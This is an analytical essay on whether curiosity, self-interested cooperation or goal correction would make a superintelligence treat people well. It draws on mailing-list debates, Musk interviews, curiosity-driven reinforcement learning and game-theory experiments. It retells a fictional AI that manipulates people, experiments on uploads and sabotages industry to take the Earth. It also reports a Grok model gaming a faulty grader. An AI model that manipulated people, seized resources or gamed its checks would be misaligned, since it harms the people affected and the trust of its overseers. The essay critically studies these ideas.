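It can be hard to tell from behaviour which kind of curiosity an agent has. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a mind that feels no curiosity but has noticed that odd things sometimes turn out to matter. It always investigates a strange squawking noise, and it digs up a discoloured patch of ground when digging takes little effort. An onlooker would probably call it curious. The difference would show only when learning something conflicted with the mind's other goals.

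### Emlyn's story

Emlyn wrote the story in the voice of the superintelligence and apologised for the anthropomorphism. The AI has a "prime directive" to be friendly, but friendliness didn't make it grow. Seeds whose main motive was to work hard for humans never got past the level of an insect brain. Telling a seed to become more intelligent only confused it, because it didn't know what intelligence was. The first design that worked had a built-in reward for satisfying curiosity.

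The AI now knows how to take the world apart and put it back together as a cube, and it is bored. It needs a bigger brain to learn more, and matter to build one. It reasons that people have turned hardly any of the Earth into computers and therefore can't need it, so it treats the planet as *terra nullius*, land that belongs to nobody. It predicts from simulations that people would object. It is not supposed to alter their brains, so it decides they would be better off in virtual reality, where it could look after them with fewer resources. It then looks for a way to make them agree.

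A few people have already uploaded their minds to computers. The AI decides that uploads "aren't really humans at all" and tests marketing and psychological techniques on a batch of them. It finds a campaign that would make people want virtual reality far more strongly than they now oppose it, and concludes that these future wishes outweigh their present ones. It then hacks the financial markets for money, opens shops that sell uploading, and sabotages industry so that the Earth's surface will be unlivable in about six months. It is serving its first customers in the last lines.

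Emlyn's AI manipulates people to get around the permission clause in Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly behaviour, and it excludes uploads by deciding they don't count. The directive only limits what the AI may do, and the AI's curiosity gives it a reason to look for exceptions.

Yudkowsky replied that curiosity needs no motive force of its own. This implies that a well-built AI would want a bigger brain only to be Friendly. Taking people's planet against their wishes would defeat that purpose. He also thought that programmers should not treat the AI like an untrustworthy human and try to close every loophole, because a properly Friendly AI would not want to exploit one.

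This is a good answer if someone can build such an AI. In the story, nobody could build one. Yudkowsky set that part aside with the phrase "however necessary or unnecessary to a functioning mind".

### Whether an AI needs a drive to learn

Emlyn had made the point on 5 September, saying that a "fundamental drive for enlightenment" keeps people moving forward and asking how else an AI would get from seed to superintelligence. Zero Powers raised the same doubt that evening. Michael Lorrey assumed that any higher intelligence would be curious, and cited dolphins and apes as well as humans. Yudkowsky replied that these were all evolved organisms, so they were not evidence about a designed mind. Later, on another mailing list, Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, described curiosity as a seed AI's default motivation, without which "it just lies in the crib and dribbles".

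Lorrey's animal examples are some evidence that a drive to explore is a good way to make a creature learn things whose use it can't foresee, but not that it is the only way. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that an AI has to do what curiosity leads humans to do, such as noticing surprises and attending to them until it can explain them, but that it may do so through some other process.

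Emlyn's worry about the seed is harder to answer, because an insect-level mind can't calculate how useful a piece of information will be to it later. But developers have since got around this with something close to the force-feeding that Zero Powers thought impractical. In the first stage of training a language model, they choose a vast amount of text and adjust the model until it predicts that text well, so the model never has to search for any of it. Making curiosity an end in itself was therefore not the only way to produce a highly capable AI.

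A curiosity drive could still arise without anyone intending it. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. It adds that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation of what is worth knowing. That seems right if the drive gets in the way of the AI's other goals. But an AI that wanted discovery above everything else would have the same reason to protect that goal as Omohundro's robot has to protect its love of chess.

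### Musk's argument

In July 2023, Musk said that he planned to train xAI's models to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He thought that a maximally curious AI was "going to be pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humanity (Fortune, 2023).

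An AI that kept people alive out of curiosity would not be benevolent, because its goal would be knowledge and people's survival would be a by-product. Musk's proposal is appealing partly because it substitutes curiosity for benevolence. If it worked, nobody would have to define what is good for people or get an AI to care about it.

He gave a fuller version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that an AI with that mission has to be curious and has to exist, so it will want intelligence to spread and last. It will also want to know, he said, "where will humanity go?" He likes Mars but finds it "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks. He described his predictions about AI as probabilities, not certainties, and said that people could not expect to control something vastly more intelligent than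 themselves.

Musk repeated the argument in October 2026 to his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to a Chinese translation on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), *马斯克最新访谈*, he said that a curious AI would want to foster humanity to see what it becomes. Asked soon afterwards whether people would end up obeying machines, he said that a far more intelligent AI would probably not care about humans at all, and would leave them alone much as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an AI that doesn't care about people would not bother to foster them, and one that finds them fascinating might not leave them alone.

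Musk's other safeguard is truth. In both interviews he cited HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep its nature secret from them. HAL concludes that it should deliver them dead. Musk argues from this that nobody should force an AI to lie or to accept contradictory axioms, because this could drive it insane. But HAL's two orders don't contradict each other, and killing the crew satisfies both. HAL has no order or wish to keep the astronauts alive, so a more truthful HAL with the same two orders could have reasoned the same way.

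Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had sought the truth about physics and made real discoveries, but nobody would want them to become more and more powerful for that reason. Musk answered that a person stuck in a system need not believe in it. He said the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, for example, had only wanted to go to the moon. Patel pointed out that von Braun had helped the Nazis anyway. The example supports Patel's case better than Musk's, because von Braun needed to understand physics correctly whether he was aiming rockets at the moon or at London.

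### The researcher and the specimen

Musk is right that a curious AI would have at least some reason of its own to keep people, unlike an AI that counts grains of sand. In terms of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, he is claiming that a curious AI would lose more by having no people to study than it would gain by using their resources.

When Patel asked whether people were the most interesting thing the AI could do with their atoms, Musk replied that eliminating humanity would allow only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and the AI would lose everything it might have learned from people. This is a much better argument than the comparison with rocks. If the AI already has the resources of a whole solar system, the Earth adds little. At the beginning, though, the Earth is nearly all it has, and leaving so much of it to people could slow its study of everything else.

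In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz also asks why an AI that cares about variety would not make many different kinds of robots. He points out that people would have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could create, not just more interesting than rocks. He also notes that Musk moves between two goals for the AI, seeing interesting things and understanding the universe. An AI with the first goal has a reason to keep humanity going. An AI with the second might prefer a simpler universe, because, Mowshowitz writes, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

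Even if people were the most interesting thing available, the AI might not need many of them. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote to within about three percentage points by asking a thousand people, and learns very little more from the next million. Studying where a whole civilisation is heading does require a civilisation, which supports Musk's argument. But a researcher who wanted to know why civilisations succeed or fail would learn more by keeping several under different conditions, some of them necessarily bad, than by watching one.

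The argument fails because a researcher's curiosity about a subject can be a reason to harm it. A biologist who finds a beetle fascinating may pin it to a board. From 1932 to 1972 the United States Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis. It left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure, because it wanted to observe the course of the disease. Emlyn's AI similarly experiments on some of the uploads because it needs to know how human minds respond to persuasion.

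Musk compares people to animals under study. He told Patel that humans could exterminate all chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. According to a second Chinese account of the Isaacson interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he thinks a curious AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. But many people who support chimpanzee reserves care about chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have fared worse when people were only curious about them. Scientists have infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis to study the disease. Fortune (2023) raised a grimmer possibility, citing the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills all but five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

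Scientists now work under rules that protect the people they study, because curiosity alone doesn't protect them. An AI would obey such rules only if it had some reason besides curiosity. Musk seems to see the need for such a reason too. When Patel asked whether reserves like the chimpanzees' were the best people could hope for, Musk said he would tell Grok, "that's your daddy", and remind it to expand human consciousness. That is a separate instruction to favour humans, and it is closer to the supergoal that Yudkowsky wanted programmers to supply.

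### Curiosity as a reward

Researchers have built programs whose training rewards novelty for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. It learns very slowly if the reward is rare, as in a game that gives points only at the end of a long maze. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by adding a reward for actions whose results the program predicted poorly.

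Their program forecasts what it will see after each action. If $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a numerical summary of what it then sees and $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is its forecast of that summary, the reward is proportional to the squared error:

$$r_t \propto \lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2 .$$

As the forecasts improve, familiar places stop earning rewards and the program moves on. To produce the summary, a second part of the program learns to infer which action led from one image to the next. Details such as leaves blowing in the wind don't help it do this, so the summary tends to leave them out.

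Pathak and colleagues tested the method in two video games, *VizDoom* and *Super Mario Bros.* The program needed far fewer interactions to reach a goal when the game's own rewards were sparse, and it explored more efficiently even when the game gave no reward. What it learned on one level also helped it explore new ones. In the runs without game rewards, the Mario player learned to dodge and kill enemies without being rewarded for either, probably because enemies blocked its way to new places and dying sent it back to places it had already seen.

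These results support part of Emlyn's story, since curiosity got programs to explore where the reward they were meant to pursue was too rare to teach them much. But curiosity also led to a well-known failure called the noisy TV problem. In 2018 Pathak and several other researchers put a virtual television in a maze and let the program change the channel to a random picture. The program could never predict the next picture, so it kept earning curiosity rewards by changing the channel, and it took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze. Leaving out irrelevant details didn't help, because the program's own action changed the picture.

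A coin toss illustrates the cause. The best forecast of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. A program also makes errors when it first predicts what a light switch will do, but its error falls to zero once it learns how the switch works. A program rewarded for prediction error will therefore eventually ignore the switch and keep tossing the coin indefinitely.

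*BYOL-Explore* (2022) outperformed earlier curiosity methods, including that of Pathak and colleagues, on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. It uses the same prediction error to train both the program's model of the world, which learns to reduce the error, and its behaviour, which learns to seek out places where the error is still large. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a different remedy in the early 1990s, rewarding *improvement* in the predictions instead of error. Tossing a coin then earns no reward, because the predictions never get better. He later described improvement as finding shorter descriptions of what one has seen. Researchers still pursue this idea, for example in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026).

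Neither reward would give people lasting protection. If the AI seeks prediction error, people will interest it while they are hard to predict, but static on a screen will interest it too. If it seeks improvement in its predictions, static will not interest it, but it will also lose interest in people once it stops getting better at predicting them. A more capable AI would probably reach that point sooner, so its curiosity would protect people for less time. People might keep inventing things that surprise it, but it would compare what it learned from them with what it could learn from anything else it could build.

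### What Grok was trained to do

Grok's behaviour may not be good evidence of whether curiosity would protect humanity. Musk announced in 2023 that xAI's models would be maximally curious, but that doesn't establish how they were trained. xAI could tell Grok to be curious, and Grok could write enthusiastically about the stars, without ever having been rewarded in training for learning something new.

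Musk's account of Grok's training describes a reward for satisfying a grader rather than for curiosity. At an event for Tesla owners in Texas on 10 October 2026, he talked about reading records of a new version's reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, says that he had found correct answers which the grading program marked as wrong. The model then tried one answer after another until it found one that would pass, and Musk thought its reasoning read like that of a person with a gun to their head. A model can satisfy a grader without being curious about anything, and when the grader rejects the correct answer, the model can satisfy it only by giving an incorrect one.

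The behaviour that testers measure in Grok models is therefore weak evidence either for or against Musk's theory. Musk could blame misbehaviour on the faulty grading, since he thinks that training an AI to accept falsehoods is what makes it dangerous. A fair test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training rewarded curiosity, and would put both in situations where they could learn more by treating someone badly.

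## Whether a powerful agent has reasons to treat weaker ones well

An agent that cares nothing for others may still treat them well because it needs them. A shopkeeper who dislikes his customers is polite to them so that they'll come back. If a superintelligence needed people in this way, they might be safe even if nobody had given it benevolent goals. Lee Daniel Crocker made a similar defence of self-interest on the Extropians list in June 1998, in a message that Leitl quoted. He argued that most selfish acts that seem evil serve self-interest only in the short term, and that criminals do worse than long-term egoists because people have to deal with each other repeatedly. A more intelligent agent should see this more clearly, but it will probably also be more powerful, and so may not need the people it deals with.

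Leitl accepted the first half of this. In September 2000 he wrote that intelligent players who meet repeatedly develop more cooperative strategies, partly because they can recognise each other and remember each other's behaviour. But he thought this didn't apply to "grossly unequal players". He saw no rational reason to be nice to anyone who couldn't reciprocate, though he added that he was nice anyway, being "only human". Soon afterwards he wrote that a human can't reciprocate to a god.

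Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, looked for a reason such a god might still care about people. She suggested that people are conscious and intelligent, and that they would be the AI's creators, but she answered both points herself: "Go tell it to the chimps." Leitl thought the gap between the AI and people would probably be wider than the one between people and viruses, and asked whether she felt any attachment to cyanobacteria, which are our ancestors too. But people, unlike viruses, can make and keep agreements, though that would help them only if the AI wanted something they could offer.

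### Leitl's evolutionary argument

Leitl mainly argued that people's wishes would not determine which AIs existed. Molloy had proposed choosing the friendliest AIs as the parents of each new generation. Leitl replied that the first AI to start improving itself would wipe out all the others, then spread mutated copies of itself through the world's networks. Copying a program is much faster than building a computer to run it on, so Leitl expected the copies to run short of resources at once, even with nanotechnology, and the less fit ones to be deleted.

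People would do badly in this competition. When Barbara Lamar asked how cooperation might affect relations between humans and highly evolved AI, Leitl answered that an AI could gain nothing from dealing with humans except the atoms in their bodies. He wrote that humans waste time, space and energy compared with machines that build themselves molecule by molecule.

When Yudkowsky asked which supergoal this would serve, Leitl replied on 2 October that it needed none, because selection begins as soon as things copy themselves imperfectly and resources are limited. He was right that selection doesn't require a goal; bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without having one. But it does require copies that differ in ways they pass on, and an AI might be able to prevent that. Atkins had pointed out a few days earlier that an AI could make its copies as perfect as it liked, though she admitted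 that they might still compete for resources. A program can already copy a file exactly and check the result, and an AI trying to preserve its goal would have a strong reason to copy itself the same way.

Leitl thought this would be very hard to keep up. The AI would have to remain a single entity or police every copy it sent to a distant place, and it would have to stop rivals from arising anywhere, including inside itself. If it failed, selection would eventually matter more than what its programmers had wanted. But his own account makes failure less likely, because the first AI to improve itself starts with no surviving rivals, which gives it the best possible chance of preventing new ones. If it succeeds, what happens to people depends on its goal, as Yudkowsky believed.

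Atkins objected that Leitl was assuming intelligent beings could come up with nothing better than survival of the fittest. She added that if he was right, everyone should work to stop anyone from ever building such a thing. Humans are some evidence for her view, since natural selection produced them and many choose to have no children. But those people leave no descendants, so over a long enough time selection could still favour people who have children. Atkins needed a reason to think intelligent beings could restrain competition permanently, but she only expressed a hope that they could.

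Jon Reeves doubted that an AI would bother to be *unfriendly*, since exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take a lot of time and energy. James Rogers similarly argued that intelligent competitors can predict the downsides of their actions, so they prefer subtle manoeuvres to brute force and give up losing positions early. Leitl replied on 6 September that dumb agents still use brute force.

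Both points are reasons to expect less violence, but an AI can take everything people have without much violence. In Emlyn's story, the AI gets hold of the Earth largely through marketing. Removing people also becomes easier as an agent becomes more capable, while the resources they occupy remain just as useful to it.

### Corporations, governments and customers

Alex Bokov thought there was already evidence about how superhuman entities behave. He called governments, very large corporations and terrorist groups "collective intelligences", and took their record as a sign that an AI would not be friendly. Yudkowsky replied on 17 October 2001 that these groups are just human individuals and no smarter than a human, since "a corporation of Neanderthals" could not outsmart a modern person. He also denied that the groups reason towards goals of their own.

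Corporations are better evidence about power than about superhuman thinking. A company can be much stronger than any of its customers without being cleverer than they are, and how it treats them depends partly on whether they can go elsewhere. Similarly, a government funded by taxes has more reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive than one funded by oil. But the people who run these organisations often have consciences, and they all need other people to carry out their orders. An AI might have neither restraint, so even a government that behaved well would be weak evidence that an AI would.

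Wallace (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, argued on the list's successor that Bokov and Yudkowsky were both asking the wrong question. He compared AI to the F-22 fighter, which flies much faster than any bird but can't refuel, repair or reproduce itself, and which engineers have no practical reason to give those abilities. He thought intelligence likewise exists only in relation to particular jobs, which humans supply. AI would therefore develop as software does, through changes that each made it more useful to people, and the question of whether it would be Friendly didn't apply to it.

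Like Leitl, Wallace described selection, but with people choosing what survives. He also expected that developers would have to understand a system to keep improving it, and would confine methods they didn't understand to isolated modules. Instead, developers have built general-purpose language models that they only partly understand. When people select systems, for example by choosing which models to release, they can end up favouring ones that only appear well behaved.

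### Trading with someone worse at everything

Leitl's claim that an AI could gain nothing from trading with humans seems to contradict David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a basic result in economics. Members of the list had argued about this in August 1999. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, wrote that it was "nothing short of religious faith" to think superintelligences would do anything with humanity except grind it up for atoms. Sandberg (1999) replied in *SI Comparative Advantage* that under Ricardo's law it makes economic sense to keep even "lesser" creatures in the economy.

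*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI both make hamburgers and cat videos, and the AI needs far less energy to make either.

| | Energy for one hamburger | Energy for one cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

Making a video takes the AI as much energy as making four hamburgers, but it takes the person only as much as making one. Both therefore save energy if they trade a video for more than one hamburger and fewer than four. Suppose the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers. The video takes the person 10,000 joules to make, and the hamburgers would have taken 20,000, so the person saves 10,000. The AI uses 10 joules to make the two hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20. So Leitl was wrong if he meant that such a trade could never benefit the AI.

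The AI would gain much more by taking the person's energy. With the 10,000 joules that the person spends on one video, it could make 500. Trade saves it 10 joules and theft would bring it 10,000, a thousand times as much. Suppose that the AI saves *g* by trading, that the weaker party's resources are worth *R* to it, that an attempt to seize them costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and that any attempt ends the trade. The AI does better by trying whenever

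$$pR-c>g.$$

If the person makes 100 videos a day, *g* is 1,000 joules a day and *R* is a million. If *c* is zero, the AI should make an attempt when its chance of success is better than one in a thousand. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* says that it would try even at one in fifty thousand, but it would then be giving up 1,000 joules for an expected 20. The longer the AI expects to keep what it seizes, the less *c* matters, because *R* and *g* grow with time while *c* is incurred only once.

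Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is correct, but it only compares trading with not trading and leaves out robbery. Ignoring robbery is often reasonable between countries, since much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. It is less reasonable when the stronger side wants only land or energy. Yudkowsky made this objection in 1999, noting that the law fails if the worst producers are using up resources that the best producers could use better. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which don't generally work as janitors.

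Robert Bradbury replied that the law applies only when both sides can do the job, which rules out the chimpanzees. He also thought that distance could protect an inefficient producer. If fetching a tenth of its raw materials took a thousand years and a century of a star's output, a superintelligence would leave it alone. In the terms used above, *c* would be larger than *pR*. Distance might protect a colony around another star, but not people who share a planet with the AI. Bradbury also doubted that there would be much to trade. As an example, he wrote that the world's best maker of flint spearheads has not floated a company on the stock market.

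Yudkowsky later applied the argument to sunlight in *The Sun is big*. The Earth blocks about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he'd pay. Selling him a biscuit for $77 would work only if he wanted one and couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. To trade for sunlight, people would have to produce more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could. Similarly, when cars arrived, many horses were sent to the glue factory because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

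Keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a slight concern for them might be enough to save them. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep humanity alive could do so with very few resources, but he says the argument depends almost entirely on the AI wanting to, and very little on the size of the Sun.

Sandberg had a better argument than Ricardo's law. He doubted that one AI would suddenly become all-powerful, and expected growing minds to buy services from many others, some almost as strong as themselves. Such an AI would risk more by stealing than an all-powerful one would, since its near-equals might join forces against it or refuse to deal with it. Weaker parties would benefit if those near-equals treated a theft from anyone as a threat to them all. But strong parties can also keep the peace with each other at the expense of the weak, as the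 European powers did when they agreed how to divide up Africa.

### Intelligence and cooperation in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether intelligent people cooperate more when they deal with each other repeatedly. The main study, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), sorted students into groups by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play the prisoner's dilemma within their group. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12.

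The students played anonymously and did not know how they had been sorted. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average before everyone changed partners. At first, high and low scorers cooperated about equally often. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues found that low scorers were more likely than high scorers to defect right after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points immediately but lost them more later.

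In other sessions, where the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, most of the difference disappeared and both groups rarely cooperated, except in one high-scoring session. Across all treatments, 792 people took part.

Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of meeting again. Tit for tat is a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. If the chance of another round is 75 per cent, a tit-for-tat player averages 48 points a round against another tit-for-tat player, while a constant defector averages 31.25. Against a constant defector, tit for tat averages 21.75 and defecting averages 25. Tit for tat therefore risks 3.25 points to gain 16.75, which is worthwhile if at least 16 per cent of partners play tit for tat. At a 50 per cent chance of another round, it risks 6.5 points to gain 10.5, and about 38 per cent of partners would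 have to play tit for tat.

Proto and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using by the end. When the chance of another round was 75 per cent, 53 per cent of the low scorers played tit for tat or something similar, far more than the 16 per cent needed for cooperating to earn more than defecting. Yet 44 per cent of the low scorers kept defecting and lost points as a result, compared with 4 per cent of the high scorers. When the chance was 50 per cent, 40 per cent of the high scorers played conditionally cooperative strategies, so cooperating and defecting earned about the same. The high scorers were better at finding the strategy that earned the most points, whether or not it was cooperative.

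High scorers do not seem to have been kinder than low scorers. Both were about equally likely to say afterwards that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. Proto and colleagues also sorted some students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone had past behaviour to respond to, but the difference became small as the session went on.

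Language models give a different result. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) used six economic games about cooperation and punishment to compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and gained less over repeated play. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models also become free-riders in public goods games, where players decide how much to put into a shared pot. Defecting can benefit a selfish player in a game played only once, but the reasoning models left themselves with less in the repeated games, so better reasoning does not always lead even to enlightened self-interest.

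### When the stronger player knows it is stronger

In the experiments by Proto and colleagues, nobody knew whether a partner was more or less intelligent. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, showed some players their own test score and roughly what their partner had scored. A hundred people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt played the same prisoner's dilemma, half of them with this information. When players had it, the odds that the higher scorer in a pair would start by cooperating fell by more than 75 per cent. A player who would otherwise have started by cooperating four times in five would do so less than half the time. Lower scorers did not change their behaviour significantly, although their odds of cooperating with a partner who defected rose by 80 per cent.

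The higher scorers may have been trying to exploit their partners, or they may have expected those partners to defect. Lambrecht and colleagues say in the published abstract that more intelligent players trust less intelligent ones less. In either case, defecting didn't benefit them, and they later went back to cooperating, having learned that defecting was a mistake against a partner who could defect in return.

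The effect also depended on the game. In another game, the two players had to settle on one of two outcomes, each favouring one of them. When the favoured player got 48 points and the other 25, higher scorers who knew they had scored higher pushed harder for their own preferred outcome. When the split was 48 to 12, they gave way more often, and the lower scorers did better than without the information. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the players used the difference in scores to settle who should get the larger share, perhaps to compensate the weaker one. That looks like a concern for fairness that people already had before the experiment, and that an AI might lack.

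Experiments with unequal resources also give mixed results. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, pairs contributed about 70 per cent of what they had when the players were equal or when the richer player was also the more productive one, but only about 55 per cent when the richer player was the less productive one. In *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, average contributions were 9.0 units when inequality was weak and 5.1 when strong. But *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* found that it made almost no difference whether one player had twice or three times as much as the other.

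Inequality therefore doesn't always prevent cooperation, but these players were far more equal than a person and a superintelligence. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* points out that many mathematical models of reciprocity treat the players as interchangeable. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* notes that experiments in which people choose their partners have typically assumed that everyone is equally able to return a favour. These assumptions leave out the players in Leitl's exception, who can't return one.

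The prisoner's dilemma shows how far his exception reaches. Let *δ* be the chance of another round and *P* the number of points a player gets in each later round once its partner has begun to retaliate. Cheating a tit-for-tat partner brings 50 points once and then *P*, so steady cooperation is at least as good only if

$$48\ge 50(1-\delta)+\delta P.$$

In the experiment *P* was 25, and cooperation beat constant defection as long as the chance of another round was above 8 per cent. But if the chance of another round is 75 per cent, a player so strong that retaliation hardly affects it does better by defecting once its *P* is above about 47.3, and greater intelligence would only help it notice this sooner.

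Greater capability can therefore make an agent either more or less likely to cooperate with weaker ones. An agent that understands its situation better is more likely to cooperate when doing so benefits it. But as it becomes more powerful, it has less to fear from retaliation and can more easily replace what its partners provide, so it benefits less often from cooperating with any particular weaker partner. The second effect would probably be larger for a mind as far above people as the posters of 2000 imagined.

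Good treatment that depends on a powerful agent needing weaker ones may still be worth having, and people can try to make the need last, for example through laws that punish theft. But like the honesty that Hall described, it lasts only while it benefits the powerful agent. A doctor who wants her patients to get well, by contrast, still has a reason to treat them when they run out of money. Leitl said that he was nice to those who couldn't reciprocate and called this irrational, but it is irrational only for someone who doesn't already care about them.

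## Whether a more capable agent corrects mistakes in its goals

Programmers who want an AI to treat people well even when it needs nothing from them have to give it the goal of helping people, and they may get that goal slightly wrong. The reliability claim is that a more capable AI would be less likely to do harm because of such a mistake. Whether this is true depends on the kind of mistake.

People tend to discover their mistakes about facts when their predictions fail. A doctor who wrongly believes that a drug lowers blood pressure expects her patients' readings to fall, sees that they don't, and changes her mind. The more medicine she knows, the sooner she notices. A mistake in a goal doesn't make predictions fail. Suppose a hospital wants its patients to be healthy but tells an AI to lower their blood pressure. The AI may predict that a large dose of a drug will lower an old man's blood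 pressure but also make him faint and break his hip, give him the dose, and see that happen. Its prediction was right and the reading fell, so the result gives it no reason to change its goal. If it learns more medicine, it will get better at lowering blood pressure.

On 5 September 2000 Yudkowsky argued that nobody could develop a superintelligence by trial and error. Its makers would have to get it right the first time, by designing an AI they could trust to recover from their mistakes "because it is one's friend". Michael Lorrey asked about mistakes the AI might make when it reprogrammed itself. Yudkowsky answered that if it was smart enough it wouldn't make any, and that otherwise it should realise it might and help people add safeguards against mistakes "that would interfere with its own goals".

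Zero Powers called this a very thin line of what-ifs and, picking up on the last words of Yudkowsky's answer, pointed out that the AI's own goals might not be *our* goals. Yudkowsky replied that evening that the plan "should be doable". He added that the AI would trust its programmers only if they were friendly, "so that trusting you is in fact the logically correct decision". This reply doesn't deal with the case Zero Powers had in mind. The hospital's AI would have good reason to accept a safeguard against bugs that made it *raise* blood pressure, but no reason to accept one that stopped it from lowering blood pressure too far.

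### Programmers' statements as evidence

*Creating Friendly AI* was partly an attempt to solve this problem. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong". If a later researcher worked out a better philosophy of Friendliness, the AI would redesign itself to match. He thought even a real, imperfect Friendly AI should be sensitive to what its programmers intended, including their intentions about which intentions mattered most.

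To allow for this, the AI would treat its description of the supergoal as a hypothesis about what Friendliness really is, and whatever the programmers said or typed as evidence. If a programmer mistyped a line, the AI could work out that it was a typo and give it little weight.

Suppose such an AI is 90 per cent confident that Friendliness means making people feel as happy as possible, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Friendliness also requires people's consent before anyone alters their brains. Putting a euphoric drug in the water supply would be worth +10 on the first theory and −60 on the second. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so the AI would go ahead if it had to decide at once.

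But it can ask the programmers first. It expects them to object 90 per cent of the time if consent matters and 10 per cent if it doesn't. If they object, the AI becomes equally confident in the two theories, the drug's expected value falls to −25, and it drops the plan. If they don't object, it becomes almost 99 per cent confident in the first theory and goes ahead. Asking first has an expected value of 7.5, compared with 3 for going ahead without asking, so the AI has a reason of its own to consult them.

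A more capable AI would also learn more from the conversation, because it would be better at judging what an objection implied. It would gain nothing by drugging the programmers until they agreed, since drugged programmers would agree whichever theory was true. But all this depends on the AI being uncertain. If it were completely confident in the first theory, no objection could change its mind and it would have no reason to ask.

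The design still requires programmers to write the rules that tell the AI what counts as evidence about Friendliness. A mistake in those rules could lead it to misread every later attempt to correct them. Yudkowsky acknowledged a similar difficulty in a message to Ben Goertzel in May 2002, writing that you can't use moral arguments to create a Friendly AI unless you already have one "that listens to moral arguments". Goertzel thought that nobody could predict from first principles whether such a goal system would be stable, and that nobody could really study the question until there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

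By June 2006 Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and called it "a legitimate example of what not to do". Later that month he wrote that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, except perhaps a derivation of the value of information, which was standard anyway.

### Hibbard's smiling faces

He made these remarks while arguing with Bill Hibbard, a researcher who had proposed in 2001 that simple machines first learn from examples to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard described the intended emotion as unconditional love for all humans.

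In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that a euphoric drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI. The AI would seem to work as long as it couldn't replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight if it tried.

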